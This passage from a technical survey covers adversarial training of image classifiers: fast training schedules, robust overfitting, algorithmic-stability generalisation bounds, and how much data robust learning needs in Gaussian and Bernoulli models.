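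Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, go much further and start from a fully trained ordinary model. They fine-tune it adversarially with a learning rate that rises slowly and then falls fast. They report 8 to 10 times less computation than PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with higher clean and robust accuracy. Some of the improvement probably comes from the shorter adversarial run, which avoids robust overfitting. In the long PGD run they show, robust test accuracy peaks early and then declines.

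The saving also depends on whether an ordinary model already exists. Jeddi and colleagues estimate that PGD training takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. If fine-tuning takes about as much computation as one ordinary run, then training an ordinary model and fine-tuning it takes about two runs' worth, or a quarter to a fifth as much as PGD training.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that robustness drops when ordinary training takes half the epochs. The learning rate may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues use one schedule that falls throughout training, so the rate has halved by epoch 50. Jeddi and colleagues start a new schedule for the adversarial phase, which lets the network change more.

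### Weaker attacks early in training

Curriculum adversarial training, which Cai, Liu and Song proposed in 2018, starts with a weak attack and strengthens it in stages. Each stage ends when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Training then resumes from that stage's best weights with a stronger attack.

Wang and colleagues compared this curriculum with their own method on CIFAR-10. The curriculum had the highest clean accuracy, 73.02%, but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, 34.61%, compared with 35.70% for PGD training and 36.57% for the late switch. These differences are small, since the PGD baseline varies by half a point between their tables.

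A curriculum may also save little time. Attacks early in training take fewer steps, but the method needs an adversarial validation test after every epoch, and it discards the last epochs of each stage when it restores the best weights. With five stages and a patience of five epochs, it could discard 25 epochs of training.

### Adversarial training at ImageNet scale

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used single-step attacks for early adversarial training on ImageNet. The models became robust to single-step attacks, and some classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and attributed it to a shortcut like the one later researchers linked to catastrophic overfitting.

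Fast methods lose more robustness on ImageNet than on the smaller datasets. Jia and colleagues report these results for a 50-layer residual network at ε = 4/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 64.02% | 34.96% | 211.2 |
| FGSM-LAW | 66.14% | 30.12% | 62.3 |
| Free | 59.96% | 28.58% | 127.7 |
| FGSM with random start | 55.62% | 26.24% | 44.5 |

FGSM-LAW trained 3.4 times faster than PGD and had better clean accuracy, but its robustness was 4.8 points lower, a result Jia and colleagues call comparable. According to *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, the amount of computation required still limits adversarial training on large datasets. The PGD baselines in both papers have a clean accuracy of 64.02%, so the papers may be quoting the same published model. If so, that model's training settings may differ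 from those of the fast runs.

The ImageNet experiments in *Generalist++* use three PGD steps instead of ten, which reduces each update from eleven passes to four. They also double the number of epochs, so the total computation falls by only 27%. AutoAttack accuracy was 0.92 points above the PGD baseline. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) starts from models trained normally on ImageNet and then trains them against a two-step attack for 50, 250 or 300 epochs. The computation saved on each update goes into longer training. At three passes per update, 300 epochs need 900 passes over the data, compared with 550 for 50 epochs of PGD-10. Evaluation with a one-step attack gave several checkpoints of the larger models nearly the same score, so the researchers used ten steps to choose between them.

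Very large models also switch to adversarial training late. In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020), the larger of two models trains normally for 425,000 steps and adversarially for the last 75,000 to save time. If an adversarial step took four times as long as an ordinary one, this schedule would take 64% less time than adversarial training throughout. The perturbations apply to the model's internal representations of images and words, and the goal is better performance on later tasks, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to altered pixels.

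AdvXL, introduced in 2024, extends adversarial training to datasets larger than ImageNet. It pretrains on low-resolution images with a weak attack, then fine-tunes briefly at full resolution with a stronger one. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels. If computation falls in proportion, a one-step attack at half resolution takes about an eighth as much computation per update as a three-step attack at full resolution.

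*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL models as image encoders, the part of a multi-modal language model that processes images. In one test, a system with the standard CLIP encoder scored 75.46 on unaltered images and 28.40 under attack at ε = 4/255. With the AdvXL-H encoder, the scores were 65.78 and 51.24. With FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder, they were 67.10 and 40.94.

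At ε = 8/255, AdvXL-H and FARE scored 35.30 and 35.72 under one attack. A stronger attack with the same ε lowered AdvXL-H to 30.32, FARE to 19.12 and CLIP to zero. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so these scores can't be used to determine how much of AdvXL-H's advantage under the stronger attack comes from its training schedule.

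## Robust overfitting and algorithmic stability

Longer training rarely harms the test accuracy of an ordinary deep network, even after the network fits its training data perfectly, but it usually harms the robust test accuracy of an adversarially trained one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust training accuracy was still rising.

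The same thing happened on three other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models:

| Dataset | Threat model | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
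| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The best figure in each row comes from a single checkpoint chosen on the test set, which could exaggerate the fall. Rice and colleagues therefore kept 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images out of training and used them to choose a checkpoint of an 18-layer residual network. That checkpoint reached 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint, so the bias is small. The ImageNet figures are less precise. They come from continued training of publicly released models, and in the ℓ∞ run the final accuracy still varied by about nine points.

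The fall in robust test accuracy seems to follow the drop in the learning rate. Smoother schedules made the fall more gradual but did not prevent it, and their best checkpoints were less robust. Wider networks were more robust at their best but still lost accuracy afterwards. Training with FGSM from a random start also led to robust overfitting, so using an attack that needs less computation does not remove the problem.

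### What early stopping explains

Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES (2019) penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and its perturbed copy. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 counted as a substantial advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end of training, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 49.4%. Plain PGD training with the same architecture, stopped at its best checkpoint and tested with the same 20-step attack, reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent methods.

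Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping, which alone gave the 18-layer network a robust accuracy of 53.1%. At the end of training, the network reached 44.8% with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights and 47.0% with an ℓ1 penalty. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 50.9%, and Cutout gave 51.2%. Combining these remedies with early stopping added little, since the best checkpoints of those runs were all between 51.4% and 53.7%. Only extra data clearly helped, with the best checkpoint reaching 59.8% after training with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

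Early stopping no longer accounts for most of the progress. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging was clearly more robust than PGD training without it, even though both used their best validation checkpoint, so averaging does more than avoid the decline in robustness late in training.

### Fitting noise, and fitting without harm

Part of any generalisation gap comes from noise in the labels. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove this for predictions under squared error. Let σ² be the noise variance, r the average error on clean training data, and s the most the predictor's output can change per unit of distance in the input. Then

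robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√r + s·ε)²

With σ² = 0.25, r = 0.01, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. A model that fits its training data more closely than the noise allows has to do worse on new data. But the same formula gives 0.24 with ε = 0, so the lemma can't explain why adversarial training has a larger gap than ordinary training.

*On robust overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) studies the perturbed examples that the attack generates during PGD training. Unlike the fixed data distribution in ordinary training, the distribution of these examples changes as training continues and becomes increasingly hard to generalise from. Robust overfitting correlates with this difficulty.

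A network can fit its training data closely and still be robust. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) construct infinitely many large networks with arbitrarily small adversarial training error and good robust generalisation, under conditions on data quality, class separation and perturbation size. They also find that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable. Since good and bad networks can fit the same data equally well, robust generalisation depends on which one the training algorithm finds. Algorithmic stability is one way to study this.

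### Why a stable algorithm generalises

An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example hardly changes the loss of the model it returns. Let A(S) be the parameters that algorithm A returns for a training set S, and write z for an example with its label. The algorithm is κ-uniformly stable if, for every z and all pairs S and S′ that differ in one example,

E [ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z) ] ≤ κ

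The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the examples. The expected robust generalisation gap is then at most κ, for three reasons:

1. Take a new example z′ from the data distribution. The expected robust risk is the expected adversarial loss of A(S) on z′.
2. The expected empirical robust risk averages the loss of A(S) on its own examples zᵢ. Because zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution, exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged: E h(A(S), zᵢ) = E h(A(Sᵢ), z′), where Sᵢ is S with z′ in place of zᵢ.
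3. The gap is therefore the average over i of E [ h(A(S), z′) − h(A(Sᵢ), z′) ]. S and Sᵢ differ in one example, so each of these terms is at most κ.

In 2016, Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded κ for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of updating weights on one example or minibatch at a time. Consider two runs, one on S and one on S′, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights and changes by at most L per unit of distance between them. Suppose it is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Most updates use an example that S and S′ share. With a learning rate of at most 1/β, such an update cannot move the two runs further apart. Only the example that differs can do that, by at most 2Lα_t at learning rate α_t, and a random draw picks it with probability 1/n. Adding up the steps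 gives

generalisation gap ≤ (2L²/n) · Σα_t

This bound shrinks as the training set grows, and it fits the good generalisation of ordinary training.

### How the maximum breaks the proof

The proof fails for the adversarial loss because maximising over perturbations creates kinks. For example, a linear model with a single weight w and the loss −ywx has the adversarial loss −ywx + ε|w|, by the closed form for linear classifiers. As w passes zero, the worst perturbation jumps from one end of the allowed interval to the other, and the gradient jumps by 2ε.

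Suppose two runs have reached w = 0.001 and w = −0.001, with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and both now train on the same example. The term −ywx moves both weights equally. The term ε|w| moves the first down by 0.01 and the second up by 0.01, so the weights cross and the gap between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. With a smooth loss, a shared example could not push the runs apart like this.

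Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) applied a general result for non-smooth losses to adversarial training. Their bound for convex losses is of order L²α√T + L²αT/n for T steps at a constant learning rate α. It doesn't contain ε, so it stays large even as ε approaches zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, use the fact that the kinks are small when ε is small. They assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, and that its weight gradient changes by at most L_z per unit of distance in the input. Two points in the same ε-ball are at most 2ε apart, so a jump from one worst perturbation to another changes the gradient by at most

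η = 2·L_z·ε

They call the adversarial loss η-approximately smooth. An update on a shared example can now separate the two runs by up to α_t·η, and for convex losses the bound becomes

robust generalisation gap ≤ L · (η + 2L/n) · Σα_t

With L = L_z = 1, ε = 0.03, n = 50,000 and Σα_t = 10, we get η = 0.06 and 2L/n = 0.00004, so the bound is 0.6004. The ε term contributes 0.6 and the sampling term 0.0004. More data would reduce only the sampling term. For non-convex losses, Xiao and colleagues derive a bound with a similar ε term.

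This analysis doesn't always improve on the older one. Ignoring constants, its ε term, LηαT, is smaller than the older L²α√T only when √T < L/η, which in the example means fewer than about 280 steps.

Setting L_z to 1 also understates the bound for ℓ∞ attacks. In a linear model with the loss −ywx, a shift of ε in every input coordinate changes the weight gradient by ε√d in Euclidean length, where d is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, L_z would be about 55.

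### Does the bound match what happens in training?

To match the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. On the two CIFAR datasets, they used ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster for larger ε, as the bound suggests. The decline was roughly proportional to T for small ε and closer to √T for large ε.

Robust overfitting under the usual schedule is harder to explain. In one of their other experiments, the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The first phase contributes 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the sum of learning rates, and the other two together contribute 0.55. About 95% of the sum has accumulated before the first drop in learning rate, yet robust overfitting mostly appears after it. This does not contradict the upper bound, but Σα_t alone does not explain the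 timing, though the constants in the bound might. L_z is a worst case over all weights. Xiao and colleagues suggest looking at its local value, which could rise as the network fits its last difficult examples, but they did not measure it.

### Early stopping and weight averaging in the theory

Stopping early leaves a larger optimisation error, so the best stopping point balances the two errors. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. For convex losses and a constant learning rate, Xiao and colleagues bound the sum of the generalisation and optimisation errors by

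(Lη + 2L²/n)·αT + D²/(αT) + L²α

The first term grows with the number of steps and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

αT = D / √(Lη + 2L²/n)

With D = 1 and the other values as before, this is about 4.1, compared with about 158 when ε = 0. With these values, adversarial training should stop almost 40 times earlier than ordinary training. In practice D and the constants are unknown, so the formula can't replace a validation set.

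Xiao and colleagues explain the cyclic learning rate in the same way. It helps because training needs fewer steps. For a given number of steps, its bound is no better than that of a constant rate with the same average.

They also prove that averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the optimisation error unchanged. The gap bound halves because, in the worst case, the two runs start together and separate at a steady rate, so their average distance over the run is half the final distance.

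This argument fits the averages used in practice less well. Pan's running average, for example, mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches. In a long run, the two sets of weights would be almost as far apart over those batches as at the end, and by this argument, averaging would bring hardly any benefit, so much of the improvement it brings must have another cause.

### A bound that does not vanish

For a fixed network with bounded weights and a bounded, continuous loss, the average adversarial loss on the training set converges to the robust risk as the training set grows, uniformly over all possible weights. The true gap must therefore go to zero for any algorithm, while the ε term keeps the bound at 0.6. Bounds that hold for any algorithm have weaknesses of their own, but they show that the ε term cannot be the whole explanation.

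Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound. For some convex, approximately smooth losses, the expected distance between the weights of the two runs is at least of order ηα√T + LαT/n. SGD can therefore be unstable, and no better proof could remove the ε term from a bound on that distance. But two runs can end at different weights and have nearly the same loss, so unstable weights allow a large generalisation gap but do not guarantee one.

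Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, respond by changing the algorithm. They keep a second copy of the weights, u, and alternate between two updates:

1. Change w to reduce the average adversarial loss plus (p/2)·‖w − u‖², which penalises distance from u.
2. Move u part of the way towards w: u ← τu + (1 − τ)w.

The two updates are stable for different reasons. If the loss is convex, the penalty gives the first problem a single minimum, even though the loss has kinks. Replacing one training example moves that minimum by at most 2L/(np). The second update is a gradient step on the Moreau envelope, whose value at each u is the minimum value of the first problem. Because the envelope is smooth, the step does not by itself increase the distance between two runs. If the first problem is solved exactly, the bound is (2L²/n)·Σα_t,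 the same as for ordinary training. In the earlier example, this bound is 0.0004.

The adversarial loss need not be convex. If the ordinary loss is smooth, adding a large enough multiple of ‖w‖² to the adversarial loss makes it convex, and a large enough p has the same effect. The bound for this case also goes to zero as n grows, but it requires shrinking steps for u and solving the first problem to within an error of order 1/n. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that even these assumptions do not fully cover deep networks.

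They first tried the method on a problem without attacks: finding the point with the smallest average ℓ1 distance to samples from a ten-dimensional normal distribution. They report that the new method's generalisation gap went to zero as the sample grew from 10 to 100,000 points, but SGD's did not. This is puzzling because, in ten dimensions, the average distance to 100,000 samples is close to its expected value for every reasonable choice of point, so the true gap should be small for both methods. The measured difference may instead reflect how they estimated the gap.

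The results on CIFAR-10 are easier to interpret. Xiao and colleagues trained a wide residual network with and without extra images labelled by another classifier, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

| Training | Adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Moreau envelope method | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| SGD, extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Moreau envelope method, extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

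The method adds 0.7 to 0.9 points with the adversarial loss and 3.3 points with TRADES, and extra data adds about 7.5 points regardless of the algorithm. Xiao and colleagues take this additivity as support for a theory with separate terms for ε and n. However, the relative sizes of these gains do not fit the worked example, in which the ε term was 1,500 times larger than the sampling term. In these experiments, more data helped much more than removing the ε term.

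The experiments also don't show that the penalty is needed. As p approaches zero with τ held fixed, the method becomes ordinary weight averaging, which Xiao and colleagues report reaches similar robust accuracy. Their method has a proof of stability that averaging lacks, but the averaging step may account for most of the gain in robust accuracy.

### Data, networks of learners and the sign function

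Uniform stability considers the worst possible training set, so its bounds are the same for easy and hard data. In their data-dependent analysis, Wang and colleagues average over training sets instead. For convex losses and a single pass through the data, their bound depends on the variance of the gradients across examples and on the difference between the robust risk at the starting weights and the lowest possible robust risk. An easier distribution or a better starting point makes the bound smaller.

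This helps explain a strange effect of data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to spoil the model. Some poisoned datasets reduce the robust generalisation gap, measured on the poisoned distribution, because they contain easily learned features. The model is still much less robust on clean data. But the new quantities appear only in terms divided by n. The term LηαT is unchanged, so the bound in the worked example would still be about 0.6.

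The ε term also survives when many learners share the work. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study K agents with N examples each. Every agent takes an adversarial training step on its own data and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours. For convex losses, the bound is the earlier one with n = KN:

2L · (L_z·ε + L/(KN)) · Σα_t

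More agents therefore reduce only the second part. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, for which the exact worst perturbation has a formula, using ten agents with ten examples each in 200 dimensions. The gap grew with ε and with the number of steps. It was smaller when all agents communicated than when each trained alone, a difference that the bound does not capture.

These analyses all assume something about the exact adversarial loss. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, instead base their bounds on the attacks used in training and testing. Their central quantity is expansiveness, roughly how strongly an attack magnifies small differences. They attribute robust overfitting in PGD training to the sign function. When a gradient coordinate changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the step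 in that coordinate reverses direction but keeps its full size, much as the worst perturbation does at a kink. Free training and FGSM also use the sign function, so if this explanation is right, they should have a similar weakness.

### Do weaker training attacks generalise worse?

The stability bounds appear to give opposite answers about cheaper attacks. Xiao and colleagues extend their convex bound to training with imperfect attacks. Let Δε be the largest distance between the perturbation that the attack finds and the worst one. The bound becomes

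robust generalisation gap ≤ ( 2·L·L_z·(ε + Δε) + 2L²/n ) · Σα_t

Xiao and colleagues infer that training with weak attacks generalises worse, and say that this also happens in practice. Since Δε is at most 2ε, a weak attack can at most triple the first term, from 0.6 to 1.8 in the worked example. They note that the bound therefore has the same order for all attacks, which may reflect the limits of their assumptions or of uniform stability itself.

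In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) favour Free training, which needs less computation, over training that finds the exact worst perturbation before every weight update. Free training updates weights and perturbations together over m replays of each minibatch. The idea that simultaneous updates generalise better comes from Farnia and Ozdaglar's earlier work on minimax problems, *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020).

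| | Xiao and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as a function of the weights | Smooth and convex | Smooth, convex or not |
| Perturbations used in training | Any, up to Δε from the worst one | The exact worst one, or those of Free training |
| Learning rate | Below a fixed limit | Shrinks in proportion to 1/t |
| Further conditions | None on how the attack works | Loss between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 ball and, for Free training, an input gradient that never gets close to zero |
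| Upper bound on the gap | Grows with Δε | Goes to zero with more data only for Free training |

For T weight updates and n examples, Cheng and colleagues' bounds have the following orders:

- exact inner maximisation: (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1))
- Free training: T^(λ′/(λ′+1)) / n

The constants λ and λ′ depend on the smoothness of the loss and the step sizes. If both were 1, the bounds would be of order √(T/n) and √T/n. With a fixed number of epochs, T grows in proportion to n, so the first bound stays constant while the second shrinks as 1/√n.

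The difference comes from how much the perturbations change when the weights change slightly. An exact worst perturbation may move to a different part of the ball, so two runs can train on quite different versions of a shared image. Free training builds its perturbation in a few steps. In the version that Cheng and colleagues analyse, each minibatch starts from fresh random noise, which two runs can share, and each step follows the normalised gradient. Two runs with similar weights therefore produce similar perturbations, unless the gradient is so small that normalising it magnifies small differences. The proof needs the lower limit on the gradient's norm to rule this out.

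The theorem does not cover the original version of Free training, which reuses old perturbations and takes sign steps in an ℓ∞ ball. With sign steps, a single coordinate of the step can reverse even when the full gradient has a large norm.

The constants also matter. For Free training,

λ′ = βc · (1 + βc/m + α_δ·ε·ψ·β)^(m−1)

Here c sets the size of the weight updates, α_δ is the attack's step as a fraction of the radius, and 1/ψ is the smallest length of the input gradient. Cheng and colleagues found gradient lengths as small as the order of 0.001 in their CIFAR experiments, which makes ψ about 1,000. With β = c = 1, m = 8, ε = 0.5 and full-sized attack steps, λ′ exceeds 10¹⁸. The bound is then almost equal to the number of epochs, counting all replays of a minibatch as one pass, and reaches 1 after the first epoch. The loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound no longer limits it. With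 the same constants and minibatches of 128, the bound for exact maximisation also passes 1 within the first epoch. A smaller attack step reduces λ′ but weakens the attack.

The two theorems are compatible because both give upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not imply a larger gap. Cheng and colleagues prove a better guarantee for Free training without proving that its gap is smaller. Xiao and colleagues allow the imperfect perturbation to be anywhere in the ball, so their bound has to cover attacks that change erratically with the weights. Cheng and colleagues base their bound specifically on how Free training computes its perturbations.

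Training with no attack shows that training with weak attacks can be stable. The updates then use only the ordinary loss, which is smooth, so the weights of two runs stay within (2L/n)·Σα_t of each other in the convex case. The adversarial loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between weights, so the robust generalisation gap is at most 0.0004 in the worked example. Xiao and colleagues' formula for imperfect attacks gives 1.2 for the same training, because Δε can equal ε.

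Such a model is still useless against attacks. Its robust risk is high on new data and almost as high on the training data, so the gap is small. FGSM training that collapses can end in the same state. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound for FGSM with a random start that is comparable to the one for Free training, but a small gap does not rule out catastrophic overfitting.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found a considerably smaller gap for Free training than for ordinary PGD training after a similar number of iterations. They found the same when they combined TRADES with simultaneous updates. A smaller gap can mean that the model generalises better, or only that it fits the training data less closely. Free training does not consistently achieve higher robust accuracy on test data. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly ahead of PGD-7 in the results of Shafahi and colleagues but 4.5 points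 behind on the fast schedule of Wong and colleagues. Comparing the two methods at equal empirical robust risk, with the same strong attack on training and test images, would show whether simultaneous updates improve generalisation or only slow fitting.

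## How much data robust learning needs

In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, extra training images helped much more than changing the algorithm. Stability theory deals with one training algorithm at a time, while sample complexity theory deals with how many examples any algorithm would need. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a simple problem where one example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with the input dimension.

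### Two Gaussian classes

In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y·θ* + noise

The noise in each of the d coordinates is normal with standard deviation σ. The learner does not know the mean vector θ*. Its length is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. Given n examples, the averaging classifier computes

w = (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and predicts the sign of w·x. Schmidt and colleagues prove three results, in which c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants:

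- **Ordinary accuracy.** If σ is at most c₁·d^(1/4), averaging has an error of at most 1% after a single example, with high probability.
- **Enough data for robustness.** Under a similar condition on σ, averaging has a robust error of at most 1% against ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε once n ≥ c₂·ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, and for smaller ε one example is enough.
- **Too little data for robustness.** If σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and θ* is itself drawn from a standard normal distribution, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½·(1 − 1/d) when n ≤ c₃·ε²√d / log d.

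A classifier that always predicts the same class has an error of ½. For a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as much data as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

### A worked example

Take d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and a θ* whose coordinates are all 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since the worst perturbation lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁,

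ordinary accuracy = Φ( w·θ* / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·θ* − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

With n = 1, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5. The calculation has four steps:

1. The noise mostly cancels in the sum of the weights, so w·θ* ≈ 10,000.
2. The average squared weight is 1 + 25 = 26, so ‖w‖₂ ≈ √260,000 ≈ 510.
3. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 5 is 4.07, so ‖w‖₁ ≈ 40,700.
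4. The ordinary accuracy is Φ(10,000/2,550) = Φ(3.92), or 99.996%. The robust accuracy is Φ((10,000 − 20,350)/2,550) = Φ(−4.06), or about 0.002%.

More examples shrink the noise in each weight to 5/√n:

| Examples | Noise per weight | Average absolute weight | ‖w‖₂ | w·θ* − ε‖w‖₁ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.07 | 510 | −10,345 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 269 | −761 | 29% |
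| 9 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 194 | 2,189 | 99% |

These values are typical, but robust accuracy with four examples varies with the training set, usually between about 23% and 34%. With unlimited data, w equals θ* and robust accuracy is Φ(10), so a nearly perfect robust classifier exists and the only obstacle is finding it with limited data.

Noise in the weights does little harm to ordinary predictions because errors in different coordinates cancel. But an attacker chooses the sign of each perturbation to match the weight, so the errors add up. When noise dominates the weights, their average size is about 0.8σ/√n, and the attack outweighs the signal until n reaches roughly 0.64·ε²σ², which is 4 in the example. In the exact calculation, robust accuracy reaches 50% between four and five examples. Replacing σ in ε²σ² with its largest allowed size, of order d^(1/4), gives the theorem's ε²√d.

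The explicit constants in the proofs are much too loose to give useful sample sizes for an example this small. At this dimension, the upper bound with explicit constants applies only when σ ≤ 0.3125 and ε ≤ 0.25. At those limits it gives a requirement of 400 examples, although the formula above gives almost perfect robust accuracy after one. The lower bound rules out only n below 0.085 in the worked example, which is no restriction. The theorems show how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but they give little information about how many a particular problem needs.

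### Why no algorithm avoids the requirement

The lower bound covers every algorithm because the attacker can hide everything that the training data has revealed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let θ* come from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of it is μ = n/(n + σ²) times the average of yᵢxᵢ.
2. To the learner, a new positive example looks like a draw from a normal distribution centred at μ, and a new negative example like a draw from the same distribution centred at −μ.
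3. If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε, the attacker may subtract μ from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and no classifier can beat a coin toss.
4. Each coordinate of μ has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works while n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d).

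The attacker uses one fixed perturbation for each class, regardless of the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same perturbations therefore work against every learning method trained on those examples, much as adversarial examples often transfer between real networks.

The data requirement also limits how much the choice of training attack can help. For linear classifiers, the requirement remains even with the exact attack, which takes almost no computation, so a stronger attack cannot remove it. Training with a weaker attack could only add further error.

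### The best possible rule

A learner can use the examples more effectively than by averaging them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest possible robust error for the Gaussian problem at every n. If θ* is known, the attacker's best move is to shrink each coordinate of the mean towards zero by up to ε. This sets coordinates smaller than ε in magnitude to zero and shrinks the others by ε. If r is the resulting vector, the best robust accuracy is Φ(‖r‖₂/σ), which a linear classifier with weights proportional to r achieves. A learner who has only examples can apply the same rule to the estimate μ, with slightly more noise.

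For the dimension, noise and ε of the worked example, but with θ* drawn from a standard normal distribution, this gives:

| Examples | Averaging | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 57% |
| 4 | 29% | 97% |
| 9 | 99% | above 99.99% |

One example is still nearly useless, since a constant prediction gets 50%. But with four examples, most of the failure comes from averaging, not from the shortage of data. The best rule ignores every coordinate in which the average of yᵢxᵢ is below about 3.6, seven times the attacker's ε, because those averages are mostly noise. Schmidt and colleagues noticed something similar with real images, where the networks trained against the largest perturbations had the highest robust accuracy for almost every strength of test attack.

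Bhagoji and colleagues report that their formula removes the logarithmic gap between the earlier upper and lower bounds. For large d, the formula gives a requirement of about ε²σ²/log d examples, which is within a factor of two of the point where the attacker can hide every coordinate. The earlier lower bound was therefore nearly right, and the missing logarithm comes from averaging. The gap between ordinary and robust learning remains close to √d. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) treats the same family of problems.

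Because the rule depends on ε, the most robust classifier is usually not the most accurate one on unaltered inputs. The robust rule discards coordinates smaller than ε, even though they help ordinary accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues show that this conflict disappears when the threat model has the same shape as the noise, for example with ℓ2 attacks and equal noise in all directions. But *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that in Gaussian models with classes of unequal size, no classifier minimises both the ordinary and the robust risk.

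### Binary inputs and the threshold

How much extra data robust learning needs depends on the distribution. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of θ* and x is +1 or −1. Coordinate i of x equals y·θ*ᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −y·θ*ᵢ otherwise. A smaller τ makes the problem harder. If τ is at least of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

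With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, a classifier that uses a single example as its weights agrees with a new example of the same class in 52% of coordinates. Its margin is 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so its ordinary accuracy is Φ(4), or 99.997%. Every weight is +1 or −1, so an attack with ε = 0.05 lowers the margin by 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, and robust accuracy falls to Φ(−1), or 16%. Even the best linear classifier, with w = θ*, has an average margin of 2,000, so its robust accuracy drops to 50% at ε = 0.2.

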